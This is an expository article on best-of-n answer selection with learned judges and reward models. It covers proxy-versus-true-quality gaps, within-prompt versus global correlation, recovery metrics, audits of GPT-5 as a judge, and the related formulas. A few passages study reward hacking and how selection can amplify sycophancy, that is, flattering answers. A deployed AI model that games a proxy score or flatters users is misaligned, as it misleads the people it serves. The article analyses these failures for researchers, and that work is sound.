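# Best-of-n selection with a learned judge: when picking the highest-scored answer gives a better answer

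## How best-of-n selection works

Best-of-n selection is a method for getting a better answer from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a separate program scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Researchers also call the method rejection sampling or reranking. It takes extra computing time for each prompt, because a system that picks from sixteen answers has to write and score all sixteen. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe selection by a learned score as the standard practice wherever no one can check answers against a known truth, which they consider the vast majority of real settings.

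### The procedure for one prompt

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long discussion thread, and n is 4. The *generator*, the language model that writes the answers, produces four summaries, called *candidates*, each from the prompt alone. The summaries differ because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a weighted list. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the generator would write much the same summary four times, leaving nothing to choose between. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found empirically that a temperature of zero worked best when a model had one guess at a problem, and 0.7 worked best when it had 100.

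Next, the *judge* gives each candidate a score, S. A judge is any learned scorer of answers. One common kind is the *reward model*, a language model with a changed final layer, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a record of which answer a person preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs so that the difference between two scores gives the odds of a human preference:

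P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S_A − S_B))

Under a Bradley-Terry reward model, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance of being preferred. A general-purpose language model can also score answers when prompted for a rating. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses GPT-5 this way, with ratings from 0 to 100. Where answers are either right or wrong, the scorer is called a *verifier*. It can be a model that estimates the probability that a candidate is correct, or a software test that the candidate passes or fails.

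The last step is to compare the four scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the whole procedure as a short algorithm that draws n independent samples from the generator, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. If several candidates share the top score, the system picks one of them at random. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that rates every summary twenty points too high makes the same choices as an accurate one. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change the choices either.

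### What the score stands for

The people who run such a system have a goal for the answer, such as a correct solution, a faithful summary, or working code. That goal is the *true objective*, and O denotes how well a candidate meets it. The judge's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for O. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the two differ because high-quality human labels are scarce and because goals such as helpfulness or safety are hard to express as a number.

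Stiennon and colleagues found a gap between their own reward model's scores and human preferences. They had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the model scored the improved versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the larger of their two reward models favoured the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. The model was biased towards longer summaries, so a system that chose by its scores would sometimes have returned a longer summary when people preferred a shorter one.

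To find out whether selection improved an answer, a study needs a measurement of O, called the *reference label*. In most studies this label is also a proxy. Human preference is the usual choice for open-ended writing, but people disagree. In the summarisation work, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. Human labels are also expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used its scores as the "gold" standard. This made very large experiments affordable, but "quality" in their results means the output of one particular model. Landesberg used stored scores for answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a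 site where users compare language models, and notes as a limitation that these labels "are still proxies".

Even in mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong, some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues note this problem in their own work, which labelled solutions by their final answer alone. It matters to a pupil who wants to learn the method, though hardly to someone who wants only the number.

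Researchers have measured the same difficulty in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a proposed code change as a success if it passes the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared that label with the decisions of the people who maintain the code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their own decisions. METR cautions that the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Tests can also reject good solutions, because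 developers often write them to confirm one specific change, as OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

Sriraman and Block question whether any true numerical quality exists behind people's choices if people only ever compare two answers. They therefore measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer beats a comparison answer, with a tie counted as half a win. A quality O on a scale from 0 to 1 is still convenient for explaining selection, and much of the literature relies on it, but for open-ended answers it is a modelling assumption.

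### Random, judged and perfect choice

A score for the chosen answer means little without something to compare it with. Landesberg sets three ways of choosing from the same candidates side by side. *Random choice* picks any candidate with equal probability, which on average is as good as asking the generator once. *Judged choice* picks the candidate with the highest S. *Perfect choice* picks the candidate with the highest O, which is possible only in a study, where the reference labels are at hand. Random choice gives the baseline, perfect choice gives the ceiling, and *recovery* locates the judge between them:

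recovery = (average O of judged choice − average O of random choice) / (average O of perfect choice − average O of random choice)

A recovery of 0% means the judge did no better than chance, and 100% means its picks were as good as the best candidate for each prompt. A second measure, *top-1 accuracy*, is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the candidate with the best reference label.

Landesberg illustrates the comparison with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect choice returns 0.90 and random choice averages 0.7425, so selection can add at most 0.1575. If the judge gives all four candidates the same score, the system has to break the tie at random, and the average quality is 0.7425, the same as with no judge. The table adds two more judges for the same candidates.

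| Behaviour of the judge | Average quality returned | Recovery | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ranks the 0.90 candidate first | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Ranks it first half the time, otherwise one of the other three at random | 0.795 | 33% | 50% |
| Ties all four | 0.7425 | 0% | 25% |
| Always ranks the 0.70 candidate first | 0.70 | −27% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the judge always picks the second-best candidate and still does worse than chance, because one candidate is far better than the rest. A random pick lands on that candidate a quarter of the time, while this judge never picks it. If the second-best candidate were at 0.89 instead of 0.70, the same behaviour would give a recovery of 91%, with top-1 accuracy still at zero. Top-1 accuracy counts every miss the same, while recovery depends on how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one, so a reader of a study needs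 to know which of the two a figure refers to.

Recovery is also a ratio of two averages over all prompts. A prompt whose candidates are equally good adds nothing to either average, while a prompt with one outstanding candidate adds a lot, so a judge's recovery depends heavily on how well it chooses when the candidates differ in quality. A high recovery doesn't mean the chosen answers are good. Selection can only return an answer the generator wrote, so if all four summaries are poor, even a perfect judge will return a poor one.

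### One choice with a fixed judge

The simplest setting is the one-step, fixed-judge case. The judge's parameters are frozen, and the generator does not change in response to the scores. The system makes one choice per prompt, without feeding the winner back for another round. Landesberg limits the study's claims to this case, which matches how a deployed system reranks its answers. Training the generator on the judge's scores differs because every update changes the kind of answer the judge scores.

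Under these conditions, the n candidates come from the same source whether or not a judge is present. The judge affects only which of them the user sees. This makes the gain from selection unusually easy to study, because anyone with a stored set of candidates, scores and reference labels can compute all three choices later and repeat this for another judge without generating new text.

### Why choosing by score is already optimisation

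Goodhart's law is that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Anyone who uses a measure to choose between cases will tend to pick ones that score high for reasons other than the quality it was meant to track.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes best-of-n as an alternative way to optimise against a reward model, one that needs no additional training but uses more computation when answering. This optimisation can be strong. If the generator writes one answer to a prompt, that answer has a 1% chance of scoring in the top 1% of everything the generator might write for that prompt. If the generator writes a hundred answers and the system returns the highest-scored, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The generator is unchanged, but users receive very different answers, and the judge's score alone determines in which direction they differ.

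The winner's score may therefore be too high. For example, two candidates might each have a true quality of 0.70, with a judge that scores each one 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low with equal chance. At least one of them gets 0.80 in three cases out of four, so the winning score averages 0.75. With eight candidates of the same quality, it averages almost 0.80, although the answer is no better. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth. The error is harmless in this example because the candidates are equally good, but when they differ, it can make a worse one win.

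### History: 2020 to 2022

The modern form of the method grew out of work on human feedback. Cobbe and colleagues point to Nichols and colleagues, who in 2020 used a sample-and-rank approach for collaborative storytelling, with a ranking model trained on human workers' preferences. That same year, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI studied summaries of Reddit posts. Researchers then commonly evaluated summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. The team considered ROUGE only a rough proxy for quality, so they collected about 65,000 human comparisons and trained reward models on them. Their main results came from reinforcement learning, but they also used best-of-n to test the scorers. They used ROUGE and the reward models to select summaries from increasingly large sets of candidates, then asked people which results were better. Selection by ROUGE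 stopped helping sooner, and at a clearly lower level of quality. Since the procedure was the same in both cases, the difference came from the scorer.

In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to school mathematics. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. They trained a generator on the problems only briefly, because longer training made its solutions too alike. The generator then produced 100 solutions to each training problem, and a separate verifier was trained on these to predict which solutions were correct. For a new problem, the generator again produced 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

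WebGPT followed in December 2021. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references, then used a reward model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the answers of the largest model with best-of-64 to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Those two figures measure the whole system. Comparing the largest model with and without best-of-64 shows the effect of selection more clearly, and there people, not the reward model that chose the answers, preferred the selected answer 68% of the time.

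By 2022, researchers had moved from asking whether selection helps to asking how far it can be pushed. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates per prompt to see how the gold score changed as selection on the proxy grew stronger.

### Two uses from 2025

Software engineering offers some of the best-documented recent examples, partly because tests can eliminate many bad candidates before a learned judge compares the rest. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes one such system for the coding agent OpenHands. The agent makes several separate attempts at the same problem. The system discards code changes that fail regression tests, which check that existing features still work, or reproduction tests, which check that the reported bug is gone. A trained critic model then scores the remaining attempts, and the system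 selects the one with the highest score. The share of problems solved rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five, without any change to the underlying agent. Choosing one of the five attempts at random would solve roughly 60.6%. Calculating the recovery, or how much of the possible gain over random choice the selection achieved, would also require the share of problems that at least one of the five attempts solved.

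*CodeMonkeys*, a system from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, uses a model to write ten candidate changes for each problem, along with test scripts. It shortlists the three candidates that pass the most of these tests, and a language model then chooses between them in a further round of steps. The system resolved 57.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Both pipelines used the benchmark's own test suite as the reference label, so METR's finding applies to their results. A problem counts as solved if the change passed the tests, even though a maintainer might still decline to merge it.

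## Agreement across prompts and agreement within a prompt

Teams usually check a judge's scores against reference labels before letting it choose answers. According to Landesberg, they commonly use a single global figure, such as the correlation across all prompts and candidates, and often take a value around 0.5 as a sign that the judge is safe to use. But this figure rises when the judge can tell easy prompts from hard ones, which best-of-n selection doesn't require because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

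### How a score splits into two parts

Suppose a generator writes two answers to an easy factual question and two to a difficult legal one. The table gives each answer's true quality O and the judge's score S, both from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how far each value is from its question's average.

| Answer | O | S | Deviation of O | Deviation of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, first answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
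| Easy question, second answer | 0.80 | 0.87 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Legal question, first answer | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Legal question, second answer | 0.30 | 0.47 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

The correlation between O and S over all four answers is 0.97, yet the judge picks the worse answer to each question. The correlation is high only because answers to the easy question are better than answers to the other one, and the judge scores them higher.

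To separate the two kinds of agreement, Landesberg writes every score and every label as a prompt average plus the candidate's deviation from it:

S = S_avg + s  and  O = O_avg + o

When the system compares two candidates for the same prompt, the difference between their scores is (S_avg + s₁) − (S_avg + s₂) = s₁ − s₂. The average also cancels from the difference in true quality, so both the choice and the gain from it depend only on the deviations.

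The global correlation keeps both parts. Its numerator is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and this covariance is the sum of one term for the averages and one for the deviations:

r = [Cov(S_avg, O_avg) + Cov(s, o)] / (SD(S) × SD(O))

There are no mixed terms, because the deviations for each prompt add up to zero. In the table, the first covariance is 0.05 and the second is −0.0005, so the judge's backward ranking barely lowers the total.

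It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of correlations. Let B_S be the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and B_O the same share for true quality. Then

r = √(B_S × B_O) × r_between + √((1 − B_S) × (1 − B_O)) × ρ

Here r_between is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and their average labels, and ρ is the *within-prompt correlation*. To measure ρ, a team subtracts each prompt's average score and average label from its individual scores and labels, then correlates the differences. This requires at least two labelled answers per prompt, so a test set with only one per prompt can be used to estimate a global correlation but not ρ.

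In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist William Robinson warned against reading correlations between group averages as facts about individuals. In his census data, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than native-born people. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. With a judge, the prompts are the groups. The global correlation mixes the relationship between prompts with the relationship within each prompt, and when most of the variance lies between prompts, it mainly reflects the relationship between prompts.

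### Two judges with the same global correlation

Suppose 80% of the variance in both score and true quality lies between prompts. The formula then becomes r = 0.8 × r_between + 0.2 × ρ, and two very different judges can have the same r.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of prompt averages | 0.50 | 0.5875 |
| Within-prompt correlation ρ | 0.35 | 0 |
| Contribution from between prompts | 0.40 | 0.47 |
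| Contribution from within prompts | 0.07 | 0 |
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Only judge A can improve a choice. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, a correlation of zero means that judge B's deviations carry no information about quality, so its top-scored candidate is no better on average than a random one, however many answers the generator writes. A team that compared the judges by global correlation would see no difference between them. It would even prefer a third judge with a global correlation of 0.52, which comes from a between-prompt correlation of 0.65 and a ρ of zero.

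With these variance shares, a global correlation of 0.47 doesn't narrow down ρ at all. A judge that ranks every prompt's candidates perfectly reaches 0.47 if its between-prompt correlation is 0.3375, and a judge that ranks them exactly backwards reaches it at 0.8375. Landesberg sketches a proof of the general result that, for any global correlation between 0 and 1 and any two levels of recovery, two data sets exist that share the correlation and differ in recovery.

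A team can also raise the global correlation without improving its choices. One way is to *calibrate* the scores, which means mapping each score to the average label of answers with similar scores. A common method, isotonic regression, never maps a higher score to a lower value, so it preserves the judge's ranking except for new ties. When Landesberg applied it to five judges, the global correlation rose by about 23% on average and the within-prompt correlation rose by about 10%, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, is therefore an imperfect guide too, because it depends on the spacing of the scores, while selection uses only their order.

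### Right-or-wrong labels and preferences

The same split applies when the labels are binary. Let O be 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for an incorrect one, let J be 1 if a verifier accepts the candidate, and let X be the prompt. The law of total covariance gives

Cov(J, O) = Cov(E[J | X], E[O | X]) + E[Cov(J, O | X)]

where E[O | X] is the average of O for one prompt, in this case the chance p that a candidate is correct. The first term records whether the verifier accepts more answers on prompts where more answers are correct. The second records whether it accepts the right ones among the answers to a single prompt.

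For example, suppose a generator solves half of the problems in a set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A verifier that accepts every answer to the easy problems and rejects every answer to the hard ones judges 90% of the answers correctly, and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.8 with correctness. But it is useless for selection, because it gives every answer to a given problem the same verdict.

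Landesberg also applies the formula to preferences, where J and O record whether the judge and the reference label favour the first of two answers. The size of the first term then depends on how the evaluators order each pair. Suppose the first answer always comes from the newer of two models, which writes better code but worse poetry. A judge can agree with people fairly often just by recognising the topic and the newer model's style, which won't help it choose between several answers from one model. If the evaluators shuffle each pair, people favour the first answer half the time on every prompt, so E[O | X] is constant and the first term is zero. Agreement on shuffled pairs therefore measures only within-prompt skill, though it still depends on how many pairs have an obvious winner.

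### An audit of 5,000 prompts

How much this matters in practice depends on how real scores and labels vary. Landesberg measured this in a March 2026 preprint, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four candidate answers each. Two candidates came from the same version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The third came from that model with a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request), and the fourth came from the larger Llama 405B.

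GPT-5 rated each candidate separately. It was told to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to reply with a single whole number up to 100. The stored Arena scores, which run from 0 to 1, served as reference labels. Landesberg estimated the uncertainty by resampling 1,000 times, drawing whole prompts because the candidates for one prompt are not independent.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
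|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | |
| Within-prompt correlation ρ | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |
| Share of score variance between prompts | 74% | |
| Share of label variance between prompts | 81% | |

Random choice picks the best of four candidates 25% of the time, and the judge picked it on roughly one more prompt in fifteen than random choice would. The judge also gave candidates for the same prompt similar scores. A candidate whose label was 0.10 above its prompt's average label scored only about 0.018 above the prompt's average score, on the same scale. The judge used only about 20 different scores, which left many candidates tied.

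Differences within prompts account for 26% of the variance in scores and 19% of the variance in labels, so the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 contributes √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the global correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompt averages. If the judge lost all ability to compare candidates for the same prompt but still agreed with the labels as well about prompt averages, the global correlation would fall only to 0.41. If its within-prompt correlation were 1, the global correlation would still be only about 0.63.

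Most systems draw all their candidates from one generator, but these came from different models and system prompts, so some of the differences within a prompt reflect consistent differences between the sources. If the larger model wrote better answers on average, a judge could gain something just by recognising its style, which would not be possible with a single generator. The candidates' quality may also vary more or less than it would with a single source. The 21.0% therefore applies to this mixture. A small pilot with one generator found an effect in the same direction but did not establish its size.

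A more serious problem is that the audit may be comparing GPT-5 with itself. It takes its labels as given from an earlier project, and a remark in its appendix implies that they are human judgements. However, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with Arena prompts and the same kinds of answers. Its reference labels are scores from the same dated version of GPT-5 that the audit names as its judge.

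Other details don't fit that reading. The 2025 paper reports that GPT-5 did not offer a temperature of zero at the time, but the audit reports using that setting. On a sample of 500 prompts, the later GPT-5.2 reached a global correlation of 0.87 with the reference labels, and it would be strange for GPT-5 to match its own scores much less closely than that. Until someone clears this up, it is safer to treat the audit as a comparison of two automatic scorers than as a measure of how well GPT-5 predicts human opinion.

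The formula for splitting the correlation holds for any labels, but the value of ρ depends on how noisy they are. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 scored each answer only once, at a temperature of 1.0, so its scores contain some random variation. Averaging over four candidates removes part of that variation from the prompt averages, but the small differences between candidates keep most of it. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, a measured ρ of 0.27 would correspond to about 0.38 with noise-free labels, and the judge would be better than the measured value suggests. Agreement can also overstate how well the judge recognises quality, because a judge and labels that come from related models may share biases.

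### The effect of obviously bad candidates

The data included a fifth answer to every prompt, a deliberately bad one from the 70B model. Landesberg left it out of the main analysis, and adding it back changed the results greatly. Sign agreement in the table is the share of pairs that the judge orders correctly, excluding pairs with tied scores or tied labels.

| | Four similar candidates | With the bad candidate |
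|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Sign agreement | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The global correlation could rise as high as 0.89 as the share of easy pairs in the test grew, even though the judge had not improved at the hard comparisons. It chose correctly 98.2% of the time when a pair contained the bad answer, while its accuracy on pairs of ordinary answers was still 67.6%.

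Subtracting prompt averages doesn't remove this inflation, because the bad answer differs from the other answers to the same prompt. It adds variation within prompts that the judge captures well, so recovery rises along with the global correlation.

Recovery can triple while users get the same answers. Suppose four ordinary candidates have an average quality of 0.76 and the best has 0.85. A judge with 21% recovery returns answers with an average quality of about 0.779. Now add a fifth candidate with a quality of 0.15, which the judge never picks. The returned answers still average 0.779 and the best candidate is still at 0.85, but recovery rises to 66% because random choice now picks the bad answer a fifth of the time, which lowers its average to 0.638.

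Whether that 66% is misleading depends on the generator. If the generator does produce a terrible answer one time in five, a judge that always avoids it helps users, and the higher figure correctly reflects that benefit. If the generator's answers are all of similar quality, the same test result is a poor guide to what users will gain. Landesberg therefore recommends testing a judge on candidates as close to one another as those it will score in use.

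### Mathematics, where most of the variation is within prompts

Prompt averages account for most of the variance on open-ended Arena prompts. To test a case where they don't, Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 problems from a public mathematics set, each with 32 candidate solutions labeled correct or incorrect.

| | Arena prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Label variance between prompts | 81% | 30% |
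| Label variance within prompts | 19% | 70% |
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Within-prompt correlation ρ | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 30% |

With binary labels, the variance within a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a candidate is correct. It is largest when p is one half, and zero when the generator always succeeds or always fails. About 30% of the total variance would be across prompts and 70% within them if, for example, the generator solved half of the problems 77% of the time and the other half 23% of the time. Most such problems have both correct and incorrect candidates, so a judge has something to choose between.

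The global correlation is a better guide in mathematics than on the Arena prompts. If the judge's scores vary between and within prompts in the same proportions as the labels, the within-prompt part accounts for about 0.21 of the 0.38 global correlation, or more than half, compared with about an eighth on the Arena prompts. The global and within-prompt correlations are also closer together. But someone who looked only at the global figures would expect the judge to be more useful on the Arena prompts, when its recovery was actually higher in mathematics.

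Recovery was still only 30%. It was 31.8% in a separate run with four candidates per problem, as in the Arena analysis, so the larger number of solutions doesn't explain the modest result. Correctness labels also avoid most of the doubts about the stored Arena scores. Selection has room to help when a large share of the variance is within prompts, but the judge must also identify the correct solutions, and with a ρ of 0.30 it often failed to do so.

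### Ranking whole models

Teams also use judges to find which of several models is best on average. Landesberg accepts that aggregate agreement is often the right measure for that task. A judge may make a large error on a single answer, but random errors mostly cancel when the team averages over thousands of prompts. If the typical error on one answer is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average over 4,961 prompts has a typical error of about 0.002. Best-of-n selection makes a separate choice for every prompt, so errors on different prompts don't cancel.

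When two models answer the same prompts, the difficulty of the prompts cancels out of the comparison of their average scores, just as it does when a judge compares two candidate answers to one prompt. But choosing between individual answers requires a stronger signal from the judge than ranking models does. A weak tendency to score better answers higher can be enough to rank two models over thousands of prompts, while still leaving most individual choices little better than chance.

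*Causal Judge Evaluation* gives an example of this, using GPT-4.1-nano, a small model about sixteen times cheaper to run than the GPT-5 reference, to rank five systems by their answers to Arena prompts. Its raw scores put 90.9% of the pairs of systems in the right order, averaged over test sets of different sizes. Calibration that also took account of answer length raised this to 94.4%. One of the five systems was deliberately bad, and it appears in four of the ten pairs. If the raw scores always placed it last, they got about 85% of the other six pairs right. One of those six compared two runs of the same model with the same instructions.

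The same small model did much worse at choosing individual answers. In a test against labels from GPT-5.2, Landesberg found a global correlation of 0.49, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2%. This test and the ranking study used different reference models, so the two results are not a controlled comparison. They still show that good leaderboard results are weak grounds for trusting a judge to select answers.

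Averaging removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. Landesberg calibrated the small judge's scores on answers from the standard Llama system, then applied the same calibration to the other systems. The estimated average quality showed no significant error for three of them, but it was about 0.31 too high on the 0-to-1 scale for the deliberately bad system. Using more prompts would not have reduced that error.

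## How much a ranking signal improves the chosen answer

The gain from picking a judge's highest-scored answer depends on how well the judge ranks the answers to a single prompt (ρ), how much those answers differ in quality (σ), and how many there are (n). An exact formula for the gain holds for any judge whose scores don't tie. A simpler formula uses only ρ, σ and n, and holds when scores and quality follow a normal distribution. In Landesberg's tests, the simpler formula comes within a few points for most judges but is badly wrong for some.

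### The exact gain for one prompt

Suppose the generator writes n independent answers to a prompt and no two scores are equal. Let F(S) be the share of all the answers the generator might write to this prompt that score below S. A candidate with F(S) = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. It wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability F(S)^(n−1). Any of the n candidates can be the winner, so selection returns answers with score S more or less often than a single random draw would, by the factor

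W = n × F(S)^(n−1)

The table shows this weight for answers at different points of the score range.

| Percentile of the score | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.50 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 75th | 1.69 | 0.21 | under 0.001 |
| 90th | 2.92 | 3.29 | 0.003 |
| 99th | 3.88 | 13.8 | 37.0 |

The weight rises above 1 at F(S) = (1/n)^(1/(n−1)). *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives this crossover for the highest of n estimates. Selection favours answers scoring above the 63rd percentile when there are four candidates, but only the top 5% when there are a hundred. With a hundred, the judge's skill across the rest of the range hardly matters.

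The average quality of the selected answer is the average of O × W over everything the generator might write. Since W itself averages 1, subtracting the average quality of a random answer leaves a covariance:

gain = E[O × W] − E[O] × E[W] = Cov(O, n × F(S)^(n−1))

Selection helps on a prompt exactly when this covariance is positive. If it is negative, the system would do better to pick at random. At n = 2, the gain is twice the covariance between an answer's quality and the percentile of its score.

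*Whether or Where?* (2026) expresses the same identity in terms of a curve that gives the average true quality at each score percentile. Two judges with the same curve produce the same gain at every n. A team with 32 labelled answers per prompt can use the identity to estimate the gain for every n up to 32.

The derivation also holds when O measures something other than quality. If O is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for an incorrect one, the chance that the selected answer is correct is p, the chance that a candidate is correct, times the average weight of the correct candidates. If 20% of candidates are correct and their average weight is 2, the selected answer is correct 40% of the time. The same calculation works for unwanted traits, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If 10% of candidates flatter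 the user and their average weight is 1.5, then 15% of selected answers flatter the user.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, by the judge's own scores, the selected answer beats a fresh random answer with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% at n = 4 and 99% at n = 100. Because this holds for every judge, even a useless one, a team that measures its win rate with the judge that made the selection will always see a high win rate and learn nothing about quality from it.

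### When more candidates cannot hurt

If average true quality never falls as the score rises, then the gain never falls as n rises. When the generator writes one more candidate, the top score either stays the same or rises, so the expected quality of the winner can't fall. The gain is zero at n = 1, so it can't be negative at any larger n.

The covariance formula leads to the same conclusion. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) applies an old inequality to best-of-n, which says that if two quantities never fall as a third rises, their covariance can't be negative. W always rises with the score, and by assumption average quality never falls with it.

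The guarantee holds only on average. On a particular prompt, the extra candidate may score highest and still be worse than the one it replaces. The guarantee also fails if quality falls as the score rises in any part of the score range, although such a judge can still produce a gain. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar pattern in a solvable regression model. Error kept falling with more samples if the judge was close enough to the truth, and otherwise there was a best number of samples.

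### The gain under a normal distribution

The exact formula needs the whole curve of quality against score. With one more assumption, a single number can replace the curve. Suppose that for a given prompt, O and S jointly follow a normal distribution. Write z for the score in standard deviations above the prompt's average. Then

O = average O + ρσz + error

where the error is independent of the score and averages zero. Each standard deviation of score is worth ρσ of quality on average. The winner has the highest z of the n candidates, and the average of that highest value, m(n), is a fixed number for each n. The error term averages out because the judge's choice doesn't depend on it, which leaves

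gain = ρ × σ × m(n)

A perfect judge has ρ = 1, so the most that selection can gain is σ × m(n). Recovery is a judge's actual gain divided by this maximum, which equals ρ for any n and σ. Landesberg derives this result as a theoretical baseline.

For an example, let quality run from 0 to 100, with a spread σ of 10 points among the answers to one prompt.

| n | m(n) | Gain with ρ = 0.3 | Gain with ρ = 0.6 | Gain of perfect choice |
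|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 25.1 |

With the weaker judge (ρ = 0.3), going from one candidate to four adds 3.1 points. The next twelve candidates add 2.2 points, and the 84 after that add another 2.2. A team using four candidates could double its gain to 6.2 points either by raising ρ to 0.6 or by keeping the same judge and generating about 31 candidates per prompt. Which option is cheaper depends on what a better judge costs to train or run, but beyond about ten candidates, each extra one improves the answer only slightly.

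A larger spread helps as much as a better ranking, since σ and ρ enter the formula in the same way. Raising the temperature is the usual way to increase the spread, but it can also make the average answer worse. If a higher temperature raises σ from 5 to 10, with ρ at 0.3 and n at 4, selection adds another 1.5 points, and the user is worse off if the average answer drops by more than that.

The gain is zero if any of the three factors is zero. If ρ = 0, the judge provides no signal, and adding candidates won't help. If σ = 0, the candidates are all equally good, so even a perfect judge can't improve the choice. With only one candidate, there is no choice to make, and m(1) = 0. These problems need different fixes, but a team that measures only the final gain can't tell them apart.

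The formula can't hold for every n, because m(n) keeps growing and real quality scales have an upper limit. With an average quality of 76 and a σ of 10, it predicts that perfect selection from 100 candidates would return an answer with a quality of 101 on a 100-point scale. The formula is more plausible for small n and for candidates in the middle of the scale.

### The same equation in hiring and breeding

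Personnel psychologists worked out the link between correlation and gain in the 1940s. Hubert Brogden, who did personnel research for the US Army, rated hiring tests by their *selective efficiency*, which is the same as recovery but uses job performance instead of answer quality. In an example from *A New Coefficient* (Brogden, 1949), a test selects 12 people out of 51. Those 12 average 4.91 on the performance measure, compared with 4.00 for all 51 and 6.02 for the 12 best performers, so the test's selective efficiency is 0.91 / 2.02, or 0.45.

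Brogden showed that this efficiency equals the correlation between test and performance if average performance rises linearly with the test score and the two distributions have the same shape. The argument carries over to picking the best of n, because if standardised scores and standardised quality have the same distribution, the highest of n draws has the same average for both. Recovery therefore equals ρ under these two conditions, even when the distributions aren't normal.

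The formula also requires a unit of performance to mean the same thing at every level of the scale. Brogden considered this reasonable for counts, such as objects produced or errors made, but thought a researcher could probably never determine whether it holds for ratings. Reference labels for open-ended answers are usually ratings, so a gain from 60 to 65 may not be worth as much to users as a gain from 90 to 95, even though the formula treats them alike.

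Animal breeders use a version of this formula called the breeder's equation. In one common form, the expected genetic improvement per generation equals the intensity of selection times its accuracy times the standard deviation of breeding values (the genetic merit that animals pass on). These factors correspond to m(n), ρ and σ, but a breeder usually keeps the top fraction of a herd, while best-of-n keeps a single answer.

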